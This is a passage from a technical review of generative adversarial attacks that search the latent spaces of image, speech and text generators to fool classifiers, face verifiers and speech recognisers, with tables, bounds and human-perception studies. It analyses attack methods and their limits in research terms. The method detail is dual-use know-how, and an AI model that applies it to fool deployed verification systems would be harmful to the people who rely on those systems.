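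The label check was a listening test with 168 people. They got 4.7% of the words wrong in the altered clips, compared with 2.2% in the originals and 18.8% in clips from an older attack that adds noise. When they compared an altered clip with the real voice of the person it was meant to imitate, they made errors or were unsure 7.8% of the time, versus 4.6% for ordinary pairs of different speakers. So people mostly heard the original words and weren't fooled about the speaker. However, Yu and colleagues selected only four clips or pairs from a much larger set for each figure, and having many listeners doesn't make up for having so few clips.

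It's also doubtful that prosody alone causes all the errors. One system transcribed an altered "Like who" as "What's wrong", although the two phrases have no similar sounds. The generator may have changed more than the delivery, as SemanticAdv probably changes more than its named attributes. To test this, a person could imitate the altered delivery. If the system transcribed the imitation correctly, prosody would be an unlikely cause.

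Other speech attacks search a different part of the generator. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes ALIF, which uses a text-to-speech model and perturbs a linguistic embedding instead of the audio.

### Rewriting a review

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacks a classifier that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. A small network converts the condition, one of ten product categories, into a vector of 256 numbers. An encoder processes the review, and a decoder writes a version for another category. This change of category should not affect whether the review is positive or negative.

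Text makes the decoder hard to train because it consists of separate words. At each position, the decoder scores every word in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. A small change in the scores usually leaves that word the same, so there is no useful gradient. During training, Wang and colleagues therefore replace the chosen word with a soft embedding, an average of word vectors weighted by the scores. Leaving out the random noise that the method adds, the weight of word $k$ with score $s_k$ is

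$$w_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

If two words score 2 and 1, the first gets a weight of 0.73 at a temperature of $\tau=1$ and 0.99995 at $\tau=0.1$. A high temperature gives a smooth average that gradients can pass through, while a low one nearly selects a single word. A category classifier can then help train the decoder to generate text in the requested category.

The category vector is continuous, but the attack tries only the other nine categories, without blending them or using these gradients. It generates a version for each and keeps the one with the highest loss on the original label.

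Wang and colleagues assume that the sentiment stays the same and report no human check, though they did balance positive and negative reviews when training the category classifier. In one of their examples, a happy knife owner writes that he "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". In the version for phones, "only switched" becomes "only problem", which makes the review less clearly positive and has nothing to do with phones.

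The table compares CAT-Gen with TextFooler and NL-adv, two attacks that swap words for similar ones. BLEU-4 measures overlap with the original text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent text. The last two rows use only sentences that fooled the original classifier.

| Measure | TextFooler | NL-adv | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 68.9 | 64.3 | 38.8 |
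| Perplexity, first language model | 1,853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| Perplexity, second language model | 1,805.4 | 1,188.5 | 868.7 |
| Perplexity, third language model | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |
| Accuracy of the retrained classifier (%) | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| Accuracy of a different architecture (%) | 85.6 | 80.5 | 51.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CAT-Gen's text is more fluent and more diverse. But TextFooler scores slightly better on fluency under the third language model, and low overlap can also mean that the new text has lost the original's content.

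They interpret the low accuracy in the last two rows as strong transfer. But with only two classes, accuracy would also be near 50% if the rewritten reviews no longer had a clear sentiment. Against that explanation, the classifier got 92.5% of new CAT-Gen reviews right after training on others with their original labels, so the text still contains some sign of the original label. Human readers would be needed to tell whether that sign is the sentiment itself or a quirk of the generator.

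### What lies between two sentences

A search could also interpolate between the latent codes of two texts, but the decoded text changes in jumps. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) added random noise to latent codes and compared the decoded text with the noise-free output. Word similarity was at least 0.99 for all five models at a noise level of 1.0, but ranged from 0.26 to 0.97 at a level of 2.0. A small step may therefore change nothing, while a larger one can replace much of the sentence.

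The same paper found that the midpoint between two texts often decodes to recognisable, locally coherent text, but that straight-line interpolation doesn't reliably preserve meaning. The midpoint between a positive and a negative review might not be a lukewarm review, and could be about something else. Bisection would still find a point where a classifier's answer changes, but someone would have to read the text to see whether the answer was wrong.

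Long steps also lose content. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) moved sentences along a sentiment direction in the latent space. Doubling the step raised the share of sentences with the intended sentiment, according to a classifier, from 36.2% to 91.8%, but lowered the BLEU score from 40.9 to 7.3.

Another option is to blend the probabilities of the next word, which always gives real words. *Q-FAKER* (2025) keeps half of the original sentence and samples the rest from

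$$p_{\text{blend}}\propto p_{\text{orig}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;p_{\text{attack}}^{\,\lambda},$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ comes from an ordinary language model and $p_{\text{attack}}$ from one adjusted for the attack. The ordinary model is there to keep the text fluent, but with $\lambda=0.97$ it has little influence. If it rates one word 1,000 times less likely than another, the blend reduces that word's relative chance by a factor of only 1.23. Keeping half the sentence doesn't guarantee the meaning either, since the new half can contradict it.

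### Checking realism without human judges

Automatic checks are most useful for traffic scenes. A program can test whether a car left the road, accelerated too hard or could have avoided a collision, but it can't easily test whether a real driver would have pulled into oncoming traffic. In speech, automatic scores can estimate sound quality, but Yu and colleagues needed listeners to confirm the words and the speaker.

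For text, perplexity can identify broken sentences along an interpolation path. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) measures it at 101 points between each of 100 pairs of texts. *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) divides the difference in meaning between the two endpoints by the total change over all the steps, so a path that passes through unrelated sentences scores low. Neither measure shows whether a fluent sentence has kept its label. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) notes that a small change to a text can alter its true label, and that labelling generated adversarial text is difficult.

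Attribute classifiers are a poor substitute for readers when the search optimises against them. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) tested a method that generates restaurant reviews by inverting an attribute classifier. A language model judge rated none of 20 outputs as a fluent review. Nine were repetition or jumbled words and characters, and the other 11 were grammatical but either incoherent or off-topic (city news, for example). The benchmark's official classifier tends to give a default answer for such degraded text, so it can label a text with an attribute that no reader would find.

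## How smoothness and dimension affect success

A generator is smooth when a small move in its attribute or latent space changes the output only slightly. Image generators are usually smoother than text generators, where a small latent step may change nothing or replace much of a sentence, but they still vary. Smoothness affects how far a search must move to cause an error and how well gradients guide it there. A space with more dimensions is also more likely to contain a direction that leads to an error.

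### Three meanings of "smooth"

Papers on this subject use "smooth" to describe the generator, the change that a search makes, and the target model's score. If a path through the latent space makes a face steadily paler, the generator is smooth along that path. A search that blends feature maps could still use very different weights for neighbouring parts of the face, which Qiu's smoothness penalty discourages. A classifier's score could also rise and fall several times along the path, and bisection may then miss the nearest error.

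### Measuring generator smoothness

The usual mathematical measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\|\le L\,\|z-z'\|$$

holds for every pair of codes. If $L=0.5$, a move of length 2 changes the image by at most 1. The constant describes the worst case, so one abrupt spot in the latent space makes it large even if the generator is smooth everywhere else.

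Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN, proposed an average measure instead. Perceptual path length is the average perceptual change per small step along an interpolation path:

$$l_{\mathcal Z}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{dist}\Big(G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t)),\;G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t+\epsilon))\Big)\right].$$

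Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random codes, $t$ is a random position between them, and slerp is spherical interpolation, explained below. The step $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 of the path. The function dist compares the two images' VGG-16 features, using weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. Karras and colleagues average over 100,000 samples.

Doubling a small step roughly quadruples this distance, so the formula divides by $\epsilon^2$. Despite its name, the measure is therefore an average of squared speed, and a low score requires change that is both small and even. If the image changes at a speed of 10 along the whole path, the score is 100. If it stays still for half the path and changes at a speed of 20 for the other half, the total change is the same but the score is 200.

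StyleGAN has two latent spaces. The search or the user draws a code $z$ from the input space $\mathcal Z$, and an eight-layer mapping network converts it into a code $w$ in an intermediate space $\mathcal W$. Each code has 512 numbers. Karras and colleagues also added a mapping network to a traditional generator, which takes its code only at the first layer. The table gives path lengths for faces, first for random positions along the path and then for the endpoints alone.

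| Generator | Space | Whole path | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | $\mathcal Z$ | 412.0 | 415.3 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | $\mathcal Z$ | 896.2 | 902.0 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | $\mathcal W$ | 324.5 | 212.2 |
| StyleGAN, no mapping network | $\mathcal Z$ | 283.5 | 285.5 |
| StyleGAN, with mapping network | $\mathcal W$ | 234.0 | 195.9 |

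The second and third rows describe the same network, which can generate the same faces from either space. Smoothness therefore depends on the coordinates the search uses as well as on the images the generator can produce.

Karras and colleagues explain the difference by a constraint that applies only to $\mathcal Z$, which is that every random code should give a face like those in the training set. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, $\mathcal Z$ must have no region for them, so it has to bend around the missing combination. $\mathcal W$ does not have this constraint, so the mapping network can straighten the directions for hair length and gender.

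A straight path in $\mathcal W$ can cross regions that the mapping network never maps to, where the generator may produce poor images. Karras and colleagues give this as the reason path lengths in $\mathcal W$ are greater when measured along the whole path than at its ends. A search that interpolates in $\mathcal W$ may therefore find adversarial examples where the generated images are least reliable.

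A smoother space also doesn't necessarily come with better images. During training, StyleGAN's Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, kept improving while its path length slowly rose, indicating a less smooth space.

### Straight paths and arcs

Nearly all codes of 512 independent standard normal numbers have a length close to $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$. When a search averages two such codes, entries with opposite signs partly cancel. This halves the variance of each entry, so the midpoint's length is about $\sqrt{256}=16$. That is more than nine standard deviations below the usual length, so the generator was almost never trained on codes this short.

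Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc. If $\theta$ is the angle between the codes, it uses

$$\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2.$$

Two random codes in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles. At the midpoint, spherical interpolation therefore gives each code a weight of about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in linear interpolation, and the interpolated code's length stays at about 22.6.

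Some generators normalise every code to a fixed length before using it. A straight path then gives the same pictures as the arc, but at an uneven pace. If the two codes are at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. Karras and colleagues use arcs in $\mathcal Z$, where codes are normalised, and straight lines in $\mathcal W$, where they are not.

### The shortest move that can cause an error

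Let $s(x)$ be the target model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose that $s$ equals $m$ at the starting image $g(z_0)$, and that the target model has Lipschitz constant $K$, so that $s$ changes by at most $K$ times the change in the image. An error requires $s$ to fall by at least $m$, so

$$m\le |s(g(z))-s(g(z_0))|\le K\,\|g(z)-g(z_0)\|\le KL\,\|z-z_0\|.$$

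Dividing by $KL$ gives the shortest latent move that could cause an error:

$$\|z-z_0\|\ge\frac{m}{KL}.$$

With $m=2$ and $K=4$, the search must move at least 1 if the generator has $L=0.5$, and at least 5 if the generator is smoother, with $L=0.1$. In both cases the image must change by at least $m/K=0.5$. The smoother generator makes the search move further to produce the same change in the image, but it does not make the target model more robust to such changes.

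Whether the extra distance matters depends on the search. In their MNIST attacks, Song and colleagues penalise changes to each entry of the code only beyond 0.1. With 100 entries, the code can move at most $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$ without penalty. This just meets the minimum distance for $L=0.5$ but is far too short for $L=0.1$. A search without this penalty could take larger steps.

A long move can also leave the region where the generator works well. Two random codes of 512 numbers are typically about 32 apart, so a move of 5 is modest. With 10 numbers, they are about 4.5 apart, so a move of 5 is longer than the usual distance between the codes of unrelated pictures.

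A smoother generator also helps the search. Images change more gradually along the path, so they are less likely to contain artefacts, and a gradient measured at one point is more likely to remain useful after the next step. But a small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee steady gradients. If one image feature equals $0.01\sin(100z)$, its slope never exceeds 1 but changes sign about every 0.03 in $z$, so the gradient is little help in choosing a step longer than that.

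Extreme smoothness makes the search impossible. A generator that produces the same face for every latent code has $L=0$, so no move in latent space can change the target model's prediction. Comparisons between generators must therefore account for how varied their images are.

### A limit on every classifier's robustness

The $m/(KL)$ bound is a lower limit on how far a search must go. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a bound in the other direction in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They showed that if images come from a smooth generator, then for any classifier, most images have another image nearby that the classifier labels differently.

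They assume that a generator $g$ produces each image from a code of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. For an image $x=g(z)$, they define the in-distribution robustness $r_{\text{in}}(x)$ as the distance from $x$ to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. An ideal search over the generator's images would find a change of this size if it did not check whether the true label stayed the same.

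The full theorem allows a more general kind of smoothness, but the Lipschitz case is the easiest to read. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the probability that a standard normal number is below $u$, and let $a_i$ be the number for which $\Phi(a_i)$ is the probability that the classifier's answer is not class $i$. Then

$$\Pr\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big)\ge\sum_i\left[\Phi\Big(a_i+\frac{\eta}{L}\Big)-\Phi(a_i)\right].$$

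If no class accounts for more than half of the images, this gives the simpler bound

$$\Pr\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big)\ge1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At $\eta=2L$, the bound implies that at least 83% of images are within $2L$ of one that gets a different label. For two equally common classes, the full formula raises this to 95%.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among regions of the latent space that contain a given share of random codes, those with a flat boundary grow least when every point within a distance $t$ is added. A flat boundary through the origin depends on only one direction, and a random code's position in that direction is usually between −2 and 2, however many dimensions there are. So most codes are within 2 of such a boundary, and at least as many are within 2 of any other boundary that divides the codes in the same proportions.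 Finally, because the generator is smooth, a latent move of $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$.

High dimension makes these distances small only relative to the length of the code. A random code of $d$ numbers has a length of about $\sqrt d$, so a move of 2 is 20% of that length when $d = 100$ and 9% when $d = 512$. If the generator is scaled so that its images have the same average length as the codes, the image changes by $2L$ relative to a length of about $\sqrt d$, which is a small change only if $L$ is much less than $\sqrt d$.

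The theorem's distance bound also shrinks as the number of classes grows. With two equally common classes, at least half of the codes lie within 0.67 of a boundary. The bound falls to 0.36 with 10 classes and to 0.20 with 1,000.

### What the theorem implies for conditional generators

The theorem counts any change in the classifier's answer, even when the new answer is correct. If the generator can draw several digits, the theorem therefore applies even to a perfect classifier and to a person sorting the images. Zhao's search also applies to a perfect classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, the distribution of natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. They also note that their bound limits the mathematical size of a change, not how noticeable it is.

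If a class-conditional generator with a fixed label draws only 3s, a perfect classifier labels every image a 3, so there is no decision boundary to find. But the same inequality is informative once the classifier makes some errors. If it fails on a share $p$ of random codes, the share of codes within distance $t$ of a failure is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+t)$. The table shows the distance within which at least half of the codes must have a failure.

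| Codes that fail at random | Distance | Share of code length, 100 numbers | Share of code length, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 13% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 23% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 31% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 37% | 16% |

Reducing a classifier's error rate on random codes a thousandfold therefore increases the guaranteed distance to the nearest error only about threefold at best. This helps explain why latent searches can succeed against accurate classifiers. However, the generator may cause some of the failures.

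The table also shows that, in the earlier example, half of the codes could need a move of 5 or more only if the classifier failed on at most about 3 in 10 million random codes.

### How close the bound comes to real classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues tested the theorem on SVHN's house numbers and CIFAR-10's small photographs, using GANs whose latent codes have 100 numbers. They estimated each classifier's robustness with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted label. The table gives the size of change within which a quarter of the images can be given a different label, as a percentage of the average length of a code or an image. "Generated" means that the altered image must also come from the generator, while "any pixels" allows any change to the image.

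| Dataset | Classifier | Latent code | Image, generated | Image, any pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Theorem's upper bound | 1.6 | 36 | 36 |
| | LeNet | 0.61 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| | ResNet-101 | 0.66 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Theorem's upper bound | 1.6 | 10 | 10 |
| | VGG | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| | Wide ResNet | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
| | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

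In the latent space, the measured distances are 2.4 to 6.4 times smaller than the bound. They are 11 to 21 times smaller for images that must come from the generator, and about 26 to 500 times smaller for arbitrary pixel changes. The latent bound needs no assumption about the generator's smoothness, so the extra gap for generated images probably comes from the smoothness estimate, which describes the most abrupt nearby change in the image. An ordinary search direction changes the image much less. DeepFool finds only an approximate minimum, so the true gaps may be larger.

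Part of the gap in the latent space may come from boundaries that aren't flat. Fawzi and colleagues show that the bound is exact for a flat boundary, and they contrast this with a checkerboard, where two classes alternate in $d$-dimensional cubes with sides of length 1. In the checkerboard, the share of codes within $\eta$ of the other class is at least $1-(1-\eta)^d$, which is over 99% for $d=100$ and $\eta=0.05$. If a flat boundary separated the same two classes, only 4% of codes would be that close.

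The CIFAR-10 distances are also very small for a search that is supposed to change the content of a picture. For a quarter of the images, a change of only about half a percent of the image's norm is enough to change VGG's classification, even though the generator produces the altered images. People are unlikely to notice such a small change, so a latent search can find something much like an ordinary pixel perturbation.

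Adversarial training increased the distance to adversarial examples tenfold for arbitrary pixel changes, but by only 40% within the generator's images and 20% in latent space. The adversarially trained network also had a higher error rate, 16.0% compared with 3.9%. These 2018 results fit Song's finding that a latent search can defeat models that resist small pixel changes.

Fawzi and colleagues suggest replacing each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and classifying that image instead. This brings the two image distances closer together, because the distance for arbitrary pixel changes is then at least half the distance within the generator's images. It does not stop a generator search, because the images in that search are already in the generator's range.

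A related theorem concerns transfer. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of generated images, and each class accounts for at most $\tfrac12-\delta$ of the first classifier's answers. Then at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}-2\delta$$

of images have a single change, no larger than $\eta$, that alters both classifiers' answers. At $\eta=2L$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 73%. The theorem shows that shared changes exist but not that a search against one classifier will find them. Song's images, for example, fooled other classifiers at most 23% of the time without added noise.

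### Why more dimensions can help a search

Song and colleagues explain the effect of dimension with a linear approximation. Near a given code, suppose the target model's score changes by $w_i$ for each unit of movement in entry $i$. If the search moves every entry by $\epsilon$ in its most harmful direction, the score changes by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

If each weight is about 1, the score changes by about $\epsilon d$ in total. With 100 entries and $\epsilon=0.1$, the score moves by about 10, although no entry changes by more than 0.1. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 1. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) drew the same distinction between random noise and adversarial changes, and derived limits on robustness for linear and quadratic classifiers.

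The argument depends on the weights keeping their size as the dimension grows. They may not, because the $m/(KL)$ bound limits their combined length to $KL$. If that length is 1, each of 100 equal weights is 0.1, and the aligned steps change the score by 1 instead of 10. With 10,000 entries, each weight is 0.01 and the change is 10. The change therefore still grows, but with the square root of the dimension, because a fixed limit on each entry allows a longer total move when there are more entries. If the total length of the move were fixed, adding entries would give no advantage.

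Limiting a search to some of the directions in a space usually increases the distance it must travel to reach a boundary. If the boundary is flat, the part of its unit perpendicular that lies in a random subspace of $k$ out of $d$ dimensions typically has length about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the distance grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. In a space of 512 dimensions, a boundary 0.67 away in the full space is about 5.4 away when the search is limited to eight random directions and about 15 away when it is limited to one. Attribute directions aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to why Qiu's search succeeded on 0.08% of faces with a single attribute weight and on 100% with separate weights for the feature map.

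### A synthetic test of dimension

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension in a simplified experiment. They took one image of each MNIST digit, shrank it to 10 by 10 pixels, and made 500 samples by adding random noise to the ten images. A small network learned to separate digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 99.6% test accuracy.

They then attacked the network in two ways, each with $k$ adjustable numbers. The additive attack adds a combination of $k$ fixed patterns to the image. The multiplicative attack is

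$$\tilde x=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,U^\top x,$$

where the $k$ columns of $U$ are the patterns and $\delta$ holds the numbers that the search adjusts. It measures how much of each pattern the image contains, rescales those amounts, and rebuilds the image from them. Each attack also had a version that set negative pixel values to zero, an operation known as a ReLU.

The network's accuracy fell as $k$ rose towards 50. The additive attack was stronger than the multiplicative one at every $k$, and the ReLU weakened both. Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks get stronger with more dimensions and weaker with more nonlinearity, which they find somewhat surprising.

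The result on dimension is convincing for this simple setting, but the one on nonlinearity is harder to interpret. For a given image, the multiplicative and additive attacks are equally linear in the adjustable numbers. The multiplicative attack may be weaker because it can only rescale patterns already in the image, so it can do little with one that is nearly absent. The ReLU is nonlinear, but it can't increase the Lipschitz constant. It removes some of the change that the search makes, so the search might need longer moves under the $m/(KL)$ bound too. Neither comparison tests a generator whose output changes more abruptly.

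One sentence in the same paper states that single-attribute attacks are more powerful than multi-attribute ones. This is probably a slip, because the surrounding argument and most of the face results support the opposite.

Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound for a linear classifier with unit weight vector $\hat w$. Its two classes are clouds of normally distributed points with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$. If an additive attack in $k$ dimensions can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the classifier's error rate $\beta$ satisfies

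$$\beta\le\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle\hat w,\theta^\star\rangle-k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat w^\top U\|_\infty\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

as long as the difference in brackets isn't negative. The first term in the brackets is the classifier's average margin, and the second limits how far the attack can shift the score. Suppose the margin is 3, $\sigma$ is 1, and each dimension adds 0.1 to the possible shift. The bound on the error rate is then 1.5% for one dimension, 14% for ten and 61% for twenty. At thirty it reaches 100% and says nothing.

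This is an upper limit on the damage, so it can show that a search with few attributes is harmless but not that a search with many will succeed. The limit is also for an additive attack on a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a face editor combined with a neural network.

### When extra dimensions add variety instead

In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) found a case where dimension made little difference. Their generator turns a random code into a perturbation instead of a picture. The perturbation changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, and the attacker can add the same one to any photograph. The training loss rewards perturbations for lowering the classifier's confidence in its original answer and for differing from one another in how they affect the classifier.

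Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator for each of seven ImageNet classifiers and tested 100 random patterns from each generator on 50,000 photographs. On average, the patterns changed the predicted label of between 77.6% (VGG-16) and 96.4% (CaffeNet) of the photographs. The standard deviation across patterns was only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, so almost all random patterns worked about equally well.

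Each code had 10 numbers between −1 and 1. A straight path between two codes stays within these limits, so the fooling rate should usually be fairly steady along it too. Results from random codes are weaker evidence than measurements along the paths, though, because midpoints tend to lie nearer the centre of the space.

With Mopuri's generator, codes of 50 or 100 numbers gave very similar fooling rates, while the patterns from 10-number codes looked more varied. This is consistent with Joshi's result, because Joshi's search has to find an error for each image and extra directions give it more chances. Mopuri's generator has already learned to cause errors from almost every code, so extra numbers can't add much.

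### Smoothing the change in the code

Shaar and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of smoothing in a modern latent search. They keep the decoder fixed, and each smoothing step replaces every entry of the change in the code with a weighted average of that entry and its neighbours.

The table shows results with parts of the method switched on and off. "Transformations" means averaging the loss over random resizes and crops, and "penalty" means penalizing large pixel changes. Success is the average over nine classifiers, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. Better copies of the original have higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS and FID.

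| Search | Transformations | Penalty | Smoothing | Success (%) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only encode and decode | – | – | – | 10.2 | 25.98 | 0.843 | 0.118 | 34.6 |
| Latent | – | – | – | 96.8 | 19.87 | 0.614 | 0.369 | 122.1 |
| Latent | – | Yes | – | 96.5 | 20.24 | 0.624 | 0.363 | 119.9 |
| Latent | Yes | – | – | 98.1 | 19.31 | 0.589 | 0.387 | 129.9 |
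| Latent | Yes | Yes | – | 98.2 | 19.76 | 0.601 | 0.381 | 128.0 |
| Latent | – | – | Yes | 82.0 | 22.98 | 0.767 | 0.204 | 85.0 |
| Latent | – | Yes | Yes | 81.9 | 23.09 | 0.769 | 0.203 | 83.8 |
| Latent | Yes | – | Yes | 90.3 | 22.06 | 0.739 | 0.237 | 97.7 |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Yes | 89.9 | 22.26 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |

Smoothing reduced LPIPS by 38 to 45% in every pairing, but it also reduced success by about 15 percentage points without the random transformations and about 8 with them. The drop was probably smaller with the transformations because fine changes don't survive resizing, so the transformations favour broad changes, which also survive the blur.

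Success fell as the blur grew stronger, from 98.2% without smoothing to 97.8% at a blur width of 0.3, 89.9% at the standard width of 0.5, and 82.3% at 1.2. The small drop at 0.3 is expected, because a blur of that width keeps about 98% of each entry's weight on the entry itself, compared with 62% at 0.5 and 17% at 1.2.

These results fit poorly with Shaar's explanation for the method's good transfer. Shaar found that the method's changes contain more broad patterns and less fine detail than those of pixel attacks, and argued that different classifiers share weaknesses to broad patterns. If so, one might expect removing more fine detail to help transfer, or at least do little harm.

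The two findings can both hold because blurring makes the change smaller as well as smoother. It averages neighbouring entries, so changes in opposite directions cancel. At the standard width, each blur shrinks a checkerboard pattern in the code to about a third of its size. Adding smoothing to the plain latent search cut the typical pixel error across the whole image by about 30%. The lower success rate may therefore come mostly from the smaller change.

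The order of operations may also reduce the attack's success. The search runs for 150 steps and smooths after every tenth, so the published algorithm ends with a blur and has no later step to repair any damage to the attack. Shaar's group could separate the effects of order and size by scaling each smoothed change back to its earlier size and ending with a few ordinary steps.

### Testing generator smoothness alone

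None of these studies varies only the generator's smoothness. Joshi's experiment changes which images the attack can reach, and Shaar's changes the search. Comparing two published generators wouldn't isolate the effect of smoothness either, since they usually also differ in image quality and variety.

The traditional generator with a mapping network offers a cleaner test. Its path length is 896.2 in $\mathcal Z$ and 324.5 in $\mathcal W$, although both spaces lead to the same image-making layers. An experimenter could start from the same faces in each space and attack the same classifier with the same loss. They would need to tune the step size separately for each space, because distances in the two aren't comparable. They would also need a penalty to keep the $\mathcal W$ search near codes that the mapping network produces, because otherwise it could reach images that the $\mathcal Z$ search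 cannot.

The comparison should record success at equal amounts of image change, the number of steps, and the labels people give the resulting images. If smoothness only changes how far a search has to move, the two searches should do about equally well once their step sizes are tuned. If steadier gradients help, the $\mathcal W$ search should need fewer steps or find errors closer to the original face.

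A second experiment could train several copies of one generator with different penalties on path length, a use that Karras and colleagues suggested for their measure. This would cover a wider range of smoothness, but the experimenter would have to check that the copies generate equally realistic and varied faces. A heavily penalised generator might achieve a short path length by generating similar faces, and a search through it would then fail for lack of variety.

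## Whether people and detectors notice

A smoother generator might also make adversarial examples harder to detect. Detection here could mean people noticing that a picture looks wrong or no longer fits its label, or software recognising an attack or the output of a generator. An image that passes one of these checks can still fail another.

| Image | Looks real | Keeps its label | Adversarial | Synthetic |
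|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a faint pixel attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary generated 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear 3 from a generator given the label 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Generated 3 that the target model reads as an 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector of adversarial examples should flag the attacked photograph and ignore the ordinary generated 3, while a detector of synthetic images should do the reverse. Neither detector can determine whether an image still fits its label. Song's crowd workers checked this, but participants in most other human studies judged only appearance.

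### Choosing between two images

Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with a random real one and asked annotators which was synthetic. Annotators who couldn't tell them apart would be right half the time. For comparison, they also attacked the same two certified classifiers with 100 steps of PGD, raising the bound on pixel changes until the success rates were close to those of the latent search.

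| Defence | Pixel bound | Pixel attack identified (%) | Latent search identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 0.31 | 92.9 | 76.8 |
| Kolter and Wong | 0.20 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

The generated digits were less noticeable than the pixel attacks, but annotators still identified them far more often than chance. If annotators guess whenever they don't spot the fake, a score of 76.8% means they spotted about 54% of the fakes, and a score of 92.9% means they spotted about 86%.

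Badly drawn digits explain little of this. In the label check, crowd workers rejected 13.4% of the images made against Raghunathan's classifier. Even if the paired test included all the rejected images and the annotators identified every one, they would still have identified about 73% of the rest.

The test had no control group of ordinary generated digits, so the annotators may have recognised the GAN's style rather than the effect of the search. Both target classifiers also resist small pixel changes, so the pixel attack had to make large ones. A pixel attack can be invisible against an undefended network, such as the one that misclassified the robin. The result is therefore evidence that latent search is less noticeable than a pixel attack only for classifiers already defended against small perturbations.

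Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on faces. They showed 77 people pairs of images, an original photograph and its adversarial version, for two seconds in random order and asked which looked more reasonable. Across the 2,620 answers, 50% would mean no preference. At the strictest verification threshold, participants chose the SemanticAdv image in 39.1% of trials and the Carlini-Wagner image in 30.3%. At a looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the SemanticAdv figure was 45.4%.

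The paper gives a margin of ±1.96 points for all three figures. This is probably a slip, since 1.96 is the multiplier that converts a standard error into the margin of a 95% interval. If the answers divide evenly between the two attacks, the margin should be about 2.6 points. The gap of nearly nine points is still too large to attribute to chance, although answers about the same image, or from the same person, aren't independent.

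The 45.4% is close to no preference, but it comes from images that rarely transferred to other verifiers. Qiu's group used the images at 39.1% against commercial services. The images that worked better on unseen verifiers therefore had more visible changes. Two seconds is also a short time to compare two faces, and someone who suspected an attack could look for longer.

### Judging one image at a time

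A person who sees an adversarial image in practice usually has no original to compare it with. Shaar and colleagues tested this by showing eight participants one image at a time and asking whether it was original or modified. The test used 50 images from each of four attacks and 50 unmodified photographs.

| Images | Judged original (%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 91.5 |
| DiffAttack | 57.0 |
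| GI-FGSM (pixel attack) | 19.2 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0 |
| P2FA (pixel attack) | 11.5 |

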